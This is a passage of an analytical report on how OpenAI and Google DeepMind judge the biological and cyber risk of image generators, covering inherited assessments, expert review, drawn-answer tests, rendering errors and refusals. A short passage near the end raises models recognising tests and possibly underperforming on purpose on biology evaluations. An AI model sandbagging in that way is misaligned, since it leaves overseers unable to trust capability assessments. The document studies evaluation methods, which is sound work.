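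New file formats could make it harder to defend the premise that a generator creates no code. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, and Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic news report, says that developers can now export drawings as SVG files. An SVG file is text in a markup language that tells a program how to draw a picture, and it can contain scripts. The model may not write these files itself, because ordinary software can convert a finished picture to SVG. But if a generator does write SVG directly, its developer can no longer say that it creates no code, and would have to argue that it can't create the kind of code that matters.

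### The inherited assessment

An inherited assessment compares the generator with a model that the developer has already tested:

1. Tests of a related model indicate that it is below every threshold.
2. The generator cannot give a user more dangerous help than the related model can.
3. Therefore the generator is below every threshold too.

Premise 2 is the difficult one. A developer can reasonably rely on it under four conditions:

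- The generator has no relevant knowledge that the related model lacks.
- Testers gave the related model all the tools that the generator can use.
- The generator's pictures, sound or video are no more useful for the dangerous task than the output that testers examined.
- The related model is far enough below the threshold to allow for mistakes about the other conditions.

The margin matters because OpenAI regards test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer scores biological help on a scale where the threshold is 100 and the alert level, at which the developer is supposed to look more closely, is 90. Its language model scores 70. If web search adds 10 points and clear diagrams add 15, the generator would score 95, which is below the threshold but above the alert level. A developer that relied on the language model's score would miss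 this. If the language model had scored 30, the generator would have scored only 55 with the same additions, and relying on the language model's result would have been safe.

OpenAI relied on its original Preparedness evaluations of GPT-4o when it launched 4o image generation. The introduction to its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) says that the generator, as part of GPT-4o, "can use everything it knows". A footnote in the full document adds that the launch triggered no further Preparedness evaluations.

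The shared architecture is a good reason to think that the generator had little knowledge GPT-4o lacked. But the original evaluations may not have covered image output. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes evaluations of audio, text and vision, and vision normally means interpreting images, not producing them. In the addendum, OpenAI warned of risks that its earlier image models did not pose. For example, it said that without safety controls, the generator could provide "schematics and instructions for making weapons".

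This may be consistent with running no further threshold tests, because OpenAI was comparing the generator mainly with its DALL·E models, which were much worse at rendering text. A diagram from 4o could be more dangerous than a DALL·E picture and still be no more helpful than the instructions GPT-4o could already write. If GPT-4o's text was well below the biological threshold, its diagrams probably were too.

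Inherited test results are less convincing for persuasion, which OpenAI still tracked in March 2025. OpenAI listed photorealism among the generator's new capabilities, but tests of text, speech and image recognition couldn't have measured how persuasive its fake photographs would be. Three weeks later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so it no longer had a threshold.

Google DeepMind gives even less reasoning for Gemini 3 Pro Image. In the model card, it reports that it evaluated Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which it based the generator, and found that it reached no Critical Capability Level (CCL). It leaves readers to infer that the same is true of the generator. It also mentions testing under its Frontier Safety Framework, which could include tests of the generator, but it reports a finding only for Gemini 3 Pro.

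Using the direct base model makes it more plausible that the two models have the same knowledge. Their tools are harder to compare because Google DeepMind gives image-quality ratings for the generator with search switched on, but doesn't say in this card whether its safety testers gave Gemini 3 Pro the same access to search.

Google DeepMind built Gemini 3.1 Flash Image on Gemini 3 Flash, part of a faster and cheaper line of models, but based its safety conclusion on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It chose Gemini 3.1 Pro because that was its most generally capable model when it published the model card, and it found that this model had not reached any critical capability level (CCL). It said its assessments showed that the image model was "likely to perform similarly" to Gemini 3.1 Pro and was therefore unlikely to reach a CCL.

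Testing the strongest model in a family can be a sensible way to cover weaker ones, because if it can't give enough help to reach a threshold, a model that is weaker in every relevant respect can't either. But Google DeepMind claimed only that the two models were similar, so Flash Image could still be better at something that matters. It's also unclear how to compare a model that answers in text with one that generates images. Google DeepMind doesn't include the supporting assessments in the card, and the performance results it does include only compare image generators with one another.

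### How can an inherited assessment fail?

Later training can make a generator better at some tasks than its base model would suggest. For example, Google DeepMind rated Gemini 3.1 Flash Image at 1,129 for visual quality and Gemini 3 Pro Image at 1,043, although Google built Pro Image on a model from its more capable Pro line. On the Elo scale, that gap means Flash Image should win about 62% of comparisons. For the factual accuracy of infographics, Flash Image with reasoning and search scored 1,114 and Pro Image 1,102, a difference within the margin of error. Flash Image is newer, and visual quality has little to do with dangerous knowledge, but the ratings suggest that generators don't reliably rank in the same order as their base models.

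Search can supply information that the base model never learned. The gain Google DeepMind reported for infographics with reasoning and search was modest, since the version with both should win about 56% of comparisons with the version without them. The test doesn't separate the effects of reasoning and search. The effect on dangerous tasks could be smaller, because a novice can already use an ordinary search engine, which both companies include in their baselines. It could be larger if the hard part is choosing a reliable source and turning it into a correct diagram.

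Reasoning can also change between versions. Arab48 reports that developers using Images 2.6 can set how much planning the model does separately from image quality. An earlier assessment is weak evidence about the highest planning setting unless the testers used a comparable setting.

An updated generator may also produce a form of output that testers have never examined. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says that users can make animated GIFs. Arab48, reporting on the system card, says OpenAI found that checking each frame separately can miss some risks, because the movement or order of the frames may violate its rules. OpenAI added controls for GIFs, some stricter than those for still images, but acknowledged that it still has difficulty detecting such violations.

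OpenAI was discussing its content rules, which is not evidence that GIFs bring a generator closer to a biological threshold. But an assessment of still images could miss dangerous help for the same reason, since a short animation can demonstrate how to tie a knot even if none of its frames would be much use alone. A developer that based its conclusion on tests of text or still images would not have measured this advantage.

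A developer may be right about what a generator can do but wrong to assume that its existing safeguards will work. Safeguards designed for text may not recognize the same information in a picture.

Checking only the request can miss many harmful images. OpenAI calculated that its prompt filter would have caught 77.2% of 685 images that broke its content rules in Images 2.0's standard mode, but only 47.8% of 464 in thinking mode. Thinking mode often turns a harmful request into a safe one before generating an image, so the remaining images may have come from prompts that were harder to recognize. The test also covered subjects such as violence and sexual content, and a filter for biological information might do better or worse. Even so, a developer can't assume a text filter will protect an image generator, and OpenAI also checks the images themselves.

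### What if the base model is above a threshold?

In the cases so far, developers inherited a conclusion that a model was below the thresholds. They could also inherit a conclusion that a model was above a threshold, but that conclusion requires different evidence.

A generator may lose some of its base model's ability. For example, it might have accurate information about a procedure but be unable to draw the steps legibly. A generator built from a model at High could therefore be below High. A developer that assumes the generator is still above the threshold may apply unnecessary safeguards, but one that wrongly assumes it is below may release a dangerous model without enough protection.

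Unnecessary safeguards can make a model refuse harmless requests. When OpenAI tested 4o image generation on prompts from outside red-teamers, adding the chat model's refusals to its other filters raised the share of safe results from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals from 94.1% to 85.6%. The extra refusals are a considerable inconvenience to users, but much less serious than helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers can therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence for applying one model's conclusion to another when it leads to more safeguards than when it leads to fewer.

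A developer whose base model is above a threshold loses its usual reason for not testing the generator. It can either apply the threshold's safeguards, adapted to images, or test the generator and try to show that the dangerous ability doesn't carry over.

OpenAI may already be in this position. It treated all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't name a base model in the Images 2.5 card, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the generator comes from a model treated as High. If it does, OpenAI's tests suggest that the generator couldn't convey enough of that model's ability through images to reach High in either category.

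Even so, OpenAI kept the safeguards for High capability in biology and described this as a precaution, as it had with Images 2.0. It announced no equivalent precaution for cybersecurity. The expert's findings about Images 2.0 may explain the difference, since OpenAI reported no similar findings about cyberattacks.

Google didn't face this problem in its two image cards, because neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached a CCL. Google DeepMind could therefore inherit a conclusion that required no additional safeguards. Under its framework, an image version can count as the same model as its base, so if the base reached a CCL, Google would have reason to treat the image version as having reached it too. The reasoning in the Flash Image card would lead to the same result, because a generator that performs similarly to a model at a CCL is probably at or near that level itself. Google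 would then need a safety case that covered images, or tests showing that the generator was less capable than its base model.

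## What did expert review of images from ChatGPT Images 2.0 find?

When OpenAI assessed the biological risk of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, it relied on neither the scope argument nor an inherited assessment. It tested the generator itself. The published account of the test and its result takes up a single paragraph of the system card, in which OpenAI describes four steps:

1. OpenAI wrote a series of prompts meant to produce an image, such as an infographic, that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins (poisons made by living things).
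2. It asked "a bioweapons expert" to judge the risk of the resulting images.
3. The expert concluded that "in limited cases" the images were accurate enough to potentially give a novice uplift on harmful tasks.
4. OpenAI set its safeguards as if the model were High in biology, and wrote a version of its biological safety policy specifically for images.

The expert's conclusion falls short of the High threshold, which requires help that "enables" novices to create a threat. An image could be useful for one part of a harmful task without enabling a novice to create a threat. Toxins also don't spread from person to person, so helping someone make one may be much less serious than helping them kill thousands of people, the scale at which OpenAI defines severe harm.

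### What the card leaves out

OpenAI describes its test of the ordinary content filters in much more detail in the same card. It used 3,112 adversarial prompts, had an AI grader judge each image ten times, and gave separate results for standard and thinking mode. For the biological test, it doesn't say:

- how many prompts it used or how many images the expert saw, so "limited cases" could mean two images in ten or two in a thousand
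- whether more than one expert took part, or whether a second would have agreed
- what scoring rule the expert followed, including how accurate an image had to be to count as "accurate enough"
- whether the expert compared the images with a chatbot's answers, a web search or a textbook diagram
- whether it tested thinking mode separately, or at all
- whether it used a version of the model that rarely refuses, as its framework recommends

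The last two omissions matter because thinking mode could have affected the result in either direction. Web search might make a diagram more accurate, but OpenAI also trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5 card that a general answer to a biology request can be safe when a detailed or actionable one would not be. If OpenAI tested thinking mode with this training in place, the expert may have seen fewer dangerous images than the model could produce.

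OpenAI has good reason to keep the prompts and images secret, but publishing the number of prompts, the number of experts and a general description of the scoring rule wouldn't help anyone make a toxin.

OpenAI had published a much fuller expert review nine months earlier, in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that almost never refused, then completed a survey on how well it did each task, how much it would help people with different levels of experience, and how it compared with other models and resources. On average, they rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, ran its own tests, and two of its virologists spent about ten hours probing the agent.

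Outside reviewers can also say what they haven't tested. In a later assessment of OpenAI's language models, SecureBio described its types of test questions and said it hadn't systematically checked whether users could get around the safeguards, so it was uncertain how well they would stop a highly motivated user. A smaller review may have been reasonable for an image generator, which can do much less than an agent that browses the web and runs code. But OpenAI could still have described what the review covered in a few sentences.

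### What does "accurate enough" prove?

Experts can quickly check whether an image is correct without making anything dangerous. An experienced biologist can tell whether the steps are in the right order, whether the labels point to the right parts and whether a missing detail would ruin the result. The finding about Images 2.0 is therefore useful evidence that image generators' frequent mistakes don't always protect against misuse.

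However, an accurate image gives a novice meaningful uplift only if the novice understands it, carries out the work it shows, and gets further than they would have with the tools of 2021. An expert can offer an opinion on each of these points, but can't settle them by checking the image for errors.

Novices also have to identify the accurate images. Suppose that, in a hypothetical set of 100 generated diagrams of a procedure, only three are correct. An expert can pick out those three and say that they might help a novice. A novice who can't tell which are correct and chooses one at random has a 3% chance of getting a correct one. Checking the diagrams against other sources would improve those odds, but some of the help would then come from those sources.

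Experts who reviewed ChatGPT agent rated its average performance on tasks such as retrieving protocols and troubleshooting as equal to a specialist's. But they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical laboratory skills and critical judgement, and were most worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

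A model's answer can be accurate and dangerous and still add little to what a library offers. The same applies to an infographic, unless it makes the material much easier to find or follow. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation in which scientists and defence experts apparently checked the accuracy and helpfulness of ChatGPT's answers to such questions. The summary above the article nonetheless describes reliable books as "probably more dangerous than AI models" for now.

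### What happened when novices went into a laboratory?

Measuring uplift directly means giving people a task and seeing whether AI helps them complete it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, including YouTube, but no language models, which is fairly close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline. The other could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

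The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance to focus on how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show either that the models hindered people or that they made no difference, since two more successes in the language model group would have put it ahead.

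The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The language model group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice had a 20% chance of completing a task with the internet alone, access would raise it to about 28% on the central estimate, with an interval of 15% to 52%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis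 would be.

Subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of forecasting, predicted the trial's results. On average, they expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language model group to complete the core tasks. That would have meant about 21 successes in the language model group, but there were only four. The forecasters were clearly too optimistic about how many novices would finish. They may also have overestimated the benefit of language models, but the trial was too small to rule out an effect as large as they predicted.

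This is a reason to be cautious about any expert's opinion of what novices can do. It is less relevant to how well experts spot wrong labels, a task that was probably a larger part of the Images 2.0 review.

The trial doesn't show whether images from Images 2.0 can help a novice. Hong and colleagues didn't measure the effect of generated images, the models were older, and the tasks may have been harder or easier than those in OpenAI's prompts. The trial also had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. OpenAI's expert claimed only that a few images might help, which is compatible with almost any result inside the interval.

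Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey skills such as sterile technique and judging the health of cells better than text does. This makes it more plausible that good generated visuals could help novices. But the participants watched existing videos, and an infographic doesn't show movement as a video does.

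### Was OpenAI right to treat the model as High?

OpenAI had a good case for acting before it had better evidence. Unnecessary refusals do much less harm than helping someone make a weapon. OpenAI had also already built biological safeguards for its language models, so adapting them to images probably took much less work than building new ones.

Waiting for a trial would have been impractical. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, about eight months after they began. OpenAI replaced Images 2.0 with Images 2.5 in less than five months, so a trial on Hong and colleagues' schedule would have produced results after most users had moved to the newer model.

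OpenAI gave another argument for precaution when it released ChatGPT agent. Its earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several improvements could together take a model over it even if each looked minor. This argument also applies to image generators, since accuracy, text rendering and search can all improve a little with each release. But it is less persuasive for Images 2.0, because OpenAI had published no earlier biological scores for image output showing how close its generators were to High.

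The main objection is that precautionary treatment makes "High" harder to interpret. OpenAI applied High safeguards in biology to ChatGPT agent after extensive testing, and to Images 2.0 after an expert had found a few worrying images. It kept the safeguards for Images 2.5, although its own tests had put that model below the threshold. Someone who knew only which safeguards OpenAI had applied couldn't tell these cases apart.

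OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology was already vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, points out that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or 100% of them. A few accurate images could be very important if 0.01% is enough, but the evidence on Images 2.0 is far from sufficient if most novices must succeed. OpenAI could apply the safeguards without saying which meaning it intended.

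It is also unclear what evidence would let OpenAI remove precautionary safeguards. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after release. OpenAI may have had good evidence for the change. But a developer that raises a rating without a definite finding can lower it the same way, and outsiders will struggle to judge either decision.

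OpenAI was clearer about its uncertainty in August 2026, when it assessed Astra's cyber abilities. It said that, based on its test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical. That sentence gives OpenAI's conclusion as well as how it would act. In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI said how it would treat the model but not how likely it thought the model was to have reached High.

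Adding safeguards still seems right. The confusion over "High" is a problem with how OpenAI reported the decision, and OpenAI could fix it without weakening the safeguards. It would need to report what it found separately from how it treated the model, for example by writing that it had not established whether the model was at High, and to say what result would change its mind.

### How could researchers measure what an image adds?

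Researchers could adapt the trial by Hong and colleagues to image generators by randomly assigning novices to four groups:

- internet only
- internet and an image generator
- internet and a chatbot
- internet, a chatbot and an image generator

Comparing the internet-only group with the group that also had an image generator would estimate uplift over something like the 2021 baseline. Comparing chatbot users with and without a generator would show how much the images added to the text. The second comparison matters more for practical risk because most users have access to both tools.

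The tasks should be harmless but require similar skills to the dangerous work, and about half of novices should be able to complete them without a generator. If a generator raised the success rate from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If it raised the rate from 5% to 7%, the same proportional increase, they would need about 2,200 per group. Hong and colleagues had this problem because so few of their participants finished the core tasks.

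The generator should be a version that rarely refuses, and participants should have to find its mistakes themselves. Some participants could instead receive the content of the images as plain text. If they did as well as those who saw the images, the benefit would come from the information rather than the pictures.

A trial with 360 people would be too slow and expensive to repeat for every release, but OpenAI could improve the expert review instead. Several experts could independently score a mixture of generated images, chatbot answers and diagrams from textbooks published before 2021, using a rule fixed in advance. The experts would easily recognise the text, but researchers could redraw the diagrams in a common style to hide which ones a model had made. If the experts flagged the textbook diagrams as often as the generated ones, a rating of "accurate enough" would be weak evidence of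 uplift. If they flagged the generated images much more often, OpenAI would have a stronger reason to treat the model as High.

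## Can tests written for language models be given to an image generator?

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI took tests designed for language models and had the image generator draw its answers. This let the company measure how much dangerous knowledge came through in the images, instead of assuming that the generator shared a language model's result. OpenAI describes three steps in the system card:

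1. It took questions from existing tests of biological and cyber capability.
2. For each question, it told the model to make an image containing a visible "reasoning scratchpad", a space for working through the problem, and a final answer.
3. It graded only the final answer, using the original test's criteria.

A harmless question might be how much flour a baker needs for 12 loaves if five loaves take 2.5 kg. The model would draw a page showing the arithmetic, with "6 kg" at the bottom. The grader would check only this answer, so it would be marked correct even if the drawn arithmetic contained a mistake.

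OpenAI tested both versions of the generator. According to OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide*, GPT-Image-2.5-Flare is a small model built for speed, while GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst produces higher-quality images. Neither crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't name the tests or give any scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the models came to the threshold. It also doesn't report the image settings, the number of attempts per question or how it treated refusals, all of which can change a score considerably.

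Having to draw its answers is more likely to lower a generator's score than to raise it. A generator can fail a question because it doesn't know the answer, can't draw it legibly or refuses to try, but it will rarely get many hard questions right without knowledge from somewhere. A score below the threshold is therefore harder to interpret than one above it, which would have been strong evidence of ability.

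### What tests does OpenAI give its language models?

OpenAI's recent tests of language models are useful background, although it may not have used the same ones for Images 2.5. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a language model for biology research, includes four tests of the kind it could have adapted:

- Biorisk knowledge asks questions about biological dangers.
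- ProtocolQA Open-Ended asks what is wrong with a laboratory procedure, and the model answers in its own words.
- TroubleshootingBench poses similar problems, based on experts' practical experience.
- Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting asks the model to choose every correct statement from a list.

These formats differ in how easily a generator can draw the answers. A multi-select answer may be only a few letters, but an open-ended one may need several sentences. If a model renders each word correctly 99% of the time, it will get every word right in about 95% of five-word answers but only 55% of 60-word answers. A grader should forgive most spelling mistakes, but not a wrong number or unit.

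Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI scored its biorisk knowledge test, which it developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, by taking GPT-Rosalind-6's most frequent answer from 32 attempts at each question. OpenAI also calculated a second score that counted refusals as correct, to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide. The model got 85.0% on this second score, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

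Cybersecurity tests often require the model to do something, not just answer a question. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common type of test, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

### How much can drawing errors lower a score?

Suppose a generator knows the answers to 60% of the questions in a test but renders only 70% of its answers correctly. If rendering errors are equally likely on every question, it will score 42% on average:

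0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

With 100 questions, a score of 42% has a 95% interval of about 32% to 52%:

42% ± 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 100) ≈ 42% ± 10 percentage points

If the developer's threshold is 50%, the model's knowledge is above it but its expected score is below it. The model would reach 50% by luck in only about 6% of such tests. But the interval includes 50%, so a careful developer would notice that the result was inconclusive.

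Asking more questions would make the mistake harder to notice, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but not rendering errors. With 1,000 questions, the interval would narrow to about 39% to 45%, and the developer could feel confident that the model was below the threshold. Because of the rendering errors, this model would have to know about 71% of the answers to score 50%.

The same generator could not be expected to reach OpenAI's 80% level for biorisk knowledge, because it would score only 70% even if it had the knowledge to answer every question. A generator with the same knowledge as GPT-Rosalind-6, which scored 85.0%, would fall below 80% if it spoiled only 6% of its correct answers.

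A developer can estimate how often the generator miswrites answers by giving it the correct answers and asking it to copy them into images. If it copies 70 out of 100 correctly, dividing the test score of 42% by 0.70 gives the right estimate of 60%. The interval around that estimate is wide, about 44% to 76%, but the developer would at least know that the test hadn't ruled out the model being above the threshold.

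The answers used in the copying test must be as long and technical as the real ones. Suppose that, of the 60 answers the generator knows, 40 are short and 20 are long. If it renders 90% of the short answers and 30% of the long ones correctly, it will get 36 short answers and six long ones right, for the same score of 42%. A copying test that used only short answers would measure a rendering rate of 90%, which would raise the corrected estimate to only 47%, and the developer would still wrongly place the model's knowledge below the threshold.

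Images 2.5 may render short answers far better than the generator in this example. GPT Image 2's low score for text in the Shanghai AI Laboratory team's benchmark came from crowded scientific figures, and a few words on a plain page should be much easier. A low quality setting could also make small writing harder to read. The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* lists quality settings from "low" to "max", and OpenAI's own framework would favour testing at the strongest setting.

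A person or program also has to read the answer in the image. A multimodal model used as a grader might guess what a malformed word was supposed to be and give undeserved credit. Simpler text-recognition software might misread a correct answer. Having people read a sample of the images would show how often the automated reader was wrong.

The scoring rule can matter just as much. On GenExam, the benchmark of exam-style drawing problems, GPT-Image-1.5 would fall below a 50% threshold under the strict rule and well above it under the relaxed one. GenExam also grades the drawing itself, such as a molecule's structure, so it can measure knowledge that a model shows in a diagram. OpenAI's method would miss that knowledge unless the model also gave the right final answer.

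### Refusals and repeated attempts

Rendering errors are partly a flaw in the test, but they also matter in real use, because someone who can't read an answer gets no help from it. A user can ask again, however. In the example, two attempts would give the generator a 91% chance of rendering a known answer correctly at least once, which would raise the share of questions it could answer from 42% to about 55%. A third attempt would raise it to about 58%. The user would still have to recognise the correct version, which is easy if the others are gibberish but difficult if they show a different, legible number.

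OpenAI's method of taking the most frequent of 32 answers could remove most of this problem. If rendering errors vary from one image to the next, the correct answer will usually appear most often, and the generator in the example will score close to 60%. The method wouldn't help with a term the model misspells the same way every time.

This method uses 32 attempts per question, so a 100-question test would require 3,200 images. OpenAI should be able to afford that, since it says its users create 4 billion images a week. If OpenAI used only one attempt per question for Images 2.5, it shouldn't compare the result with a threshold based on 32 attempts.

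Refusals can have a similar effect, as two of OpenAI's language models show. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI allows it to answer more biology questions. Infobae reports that Astra refused 29.2% of the biorisk knowledge questions and Rosalind 9.4%. When OpenAI didn't count refusals as correct, Astra scored 63.3% and Rosalind 78.3%. Because the models share the same weights, this 15-point gap mostly reflects a difference in refusals rather than in knowledge. Rosalind was below the 80% level on this score, but above it when OpenAI counted refusals as correct.

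The same would happen to the generator in the example. If it refused 20% of questions regardless of whether it knew the answers, its score would fall from 42% to about 34%. Counting the refusals as correct would raise the score to about 54%, above the 50% threshold.

Refusals are harder to identify in images than in text. When OpenAI tested the ordinary content safeguards for Sunburst, 77.0% of adversarial prompts produced a safe image, and the safeguards blocked an unsafe image in another 21.9% of cases. If a generator responded to a biology question with a harmless but vague picture, the response would probably be marked wrong rather than recorded as a refusal, so counting refusals as correct wouldn't make up for this. A better solution would be to switch off the filters and test a version of the model that almost never refuses.

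### Does an image have enough room for reasoning?

A language model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers a difficult question. An image generator's scratchpad has to fit on the page it draws, which may have room for only a few hundred legible words. The generator could therefore fail a long problem because it has too little room to work out the answer, even if it has learned every fact required.

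The scratchpad also helps only if the model produces it before arriving at the answer. An autoregressive generator could write the working first and use it to reach the answer. A diffusion model refines the whole picture at once, so the working and the answer may take shape together, and the scratchpad might then only look like working. OpenAI doesn't describe the architecture of Images 2.5 in the card.

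OpenAI could run the same questions with and without a scratchpad. If the scores were the same, the drawn working probably wasn't helping. OpenAI could also grade the scratchpads separately, without changing the main score. Correct working with an illegible answer would suggest that the model knew the answer, while nonsense in both places would suggest that it didn't. Reading the scratchpads would give some of the same information as a copying test without needing more images.

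Video would allow a grader to check the steps as well as the final answer. For example, a video generator could solve a maze by showing a line moving from the entrance to the exit, and the grader could fail the video if the line passed through a wall. For a written question, the generator could put one step in each frame instead of fitting all its working on a single page. But it would also have more chances to make a rendering error, and if it changed a number between frames, later steps could be wrong.

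### Which model answered the question?

An image generator may get help from a language model. Developers can send requests to Flare directly or let a language model use it as a tool. In thinking mode, Images 2.0 also draws on OpenAI's reasoning system. If a language model solves the problem and passes the answer on for the generator to render, the score would reflect the language model's knowledge, minus any points lost to rendering errors.

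OpenAI says it instructed "the model" to generate the images and tested it "through its native image modality". This suggests that the generator answered the questions itself, but another model could have planned the images first.

OpenAI has good reasons to test the generator both alone and as part of the whole system. Testing it alone would show what someone could get by sending it requests directly, which matters if it will draw an answer that a chatbot would refuse to write. Testing the whole system would show what an ordinary ChatGPT user could get, and would more closely follow the framework's recommendation to use the best supporting software available.

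The two results could be very different, because OpenAI's best language models reach much higher thresholds than its image generators. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that both models, released in November 2026, meet the High threshold in biology and the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A generator that got its answers from one of them might score almost as well as the language model itself. That score would matter a great deal if the combined system's safeguards didn't detect the answer in a picture, though it wouldn't prove that the generator itself had the knowledge.

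Even a small difference in tools can make a comparison unfair. On 30 October, OpenAI corrected a biology result in its GPT-6 Astra card from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae reports that SecureBio had obtained the original score with web search, while the comparison models had none. The change could have been larger for an image generator, which may depend more on search for technical facts.

A language model that plans the image could also lower the score if it recognises the test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz worries that such models may deliberately do badly on biology tests. OpenAI has reported no sign of this in its image generators, but a request for a scratchpad and a final answer closely resembles a test.

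### What about tasks that require running code?

OpenAI's method works for questions that a model can answer in one image, but not for tests in which the model has to enter a command, see what happens and decide what to do next. One such test is RemoteExploitBench. *An AI model that can hack?* in Business Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the test's tasks against business software including GitLab and PostgreSQL. An image generator can't attempt those tasks unless other software acts on its pictures.

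Testers could build software that reads a command from each image, runs it in an isolated practice system and gives the result back to the generator. Flare accepts text and images, so it could receive the result in either form. A generator that rendered 95% of its commands correctly would get through 20 commands without an error only about 36% of the time, although it could often correct a mistake after seeing an error message.

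If OpenAI adapted only question-and-answer tests, its cyber result shows that Images 2.5 lacked the knowledge to reach High by drawing its answers. The result doesn't directly measure whether the model could take part in an attack. OpenAI's conclusion is still probably right, because an attacker would have the same trouble as the testers getting working code out of pictures, and would usually do better with a language model.

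The biological result is less certain. A novice can understand a diagram despite a misspelled label, and may learn more from its layout than from any written answer. OpenAI's test does not count this, so it is more likely to understate how much a generator could help in biology than in cybersecurity.

### Can the test and the expert both be right?

OpenAI's result for Images 2.5 is compatible with the expert finding that a few images from Images 2.0 were accurate enough to potentially help a novice. The test measured how often the model answered set questions correctly, while the expert judged the usefulness of particular pictures. A model can do badly on average and still produce some good pictures. If a generator answers 45 out of 100 questions correctly and the threshold is 80, it falls far below the threshold, but a few of its correct answers might still be useful to someone attempting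 a harmful task.

The two exercises also test different abilities. Someone might draw a very good diagram of how to shape a loaf but be unable to explain why another baker's bread came out dense. That person would do well in a review of drawings and badly in a troubleshooting test. Another person might know why the bread was dense but draw a diagram that nobody could follow.

Neither exercise shows whether novices could create a biological threat with the model's help. The written tests cover more questions and have a fixed scoring rule, so OpenAI can repeat them for each new generator. The expert review is closer to how people would use an image, but it depends more on one person's judgement and on which images they see.

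OpenAI would have learned more by using both methods on Images 2.5. OpenAI says the new model's infographics are more accurate and better laid out than its predecessor's. The expert's concern about Images 2.0 was based on its accuracy, and a clearer layout could make an accurate picture easier for a novice to follow. The new test graded only the final answers, and OpenAI doesn't report showing images from Images 2.5 to an expert. The generator could therefore have become more useful to a novice without its test score changing. That possibility is a good reason for OpenAI's decision to keep the biological safeguards despite the result.

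### ChatGPT Images 2.6

OpenAI's November release, Images 2.6, again comes in Flare and Sunburst versions. On its safety hub, OpenAI says the system card covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. It is unclear from that description whether the company repeated, changed or dropped the scratchpad test, but the changes to the product affect how well the test would work.

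OpenAI recommends the medium and high settings of the new planning control for detailed instructions and scenes with several elements, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). A page with a technical question, a scratchpad and an answer fits that description, so a test at the low setting could underestimate the model. Running the same questions at each setting would show how much the planning helped.

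Animated GIFs could give the model more room to reason, since it could put a different step in each frame, but they would require a new grading rule. Grading only the last frame might miss a correct answer that appeared earlier, and accepting an answer from any frame would let the model make several guesses. OpenAI could avoid both problems by telling the model in advance which frame to use for its final answer.

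SVG export could remove much of the legibility problem, but only if the model writes the file itself and stores its answer as ordinary characters. A grader could then read the answer from the file without interpreting the shapes of letters.

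## How are voice models judged?

Voice models are easier than image generators to test with questions written for language models, because software can read a question aloud and transcribe the spoken answer. But a transcript leaves out tone and timing, so developers have to decide whether speech needs its own tests. Some voice models also pass hard questions to a stronger text model, so developers have to decide whether to judge the voice model alone or together with the text model.

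### Testing GPT-4o in speech

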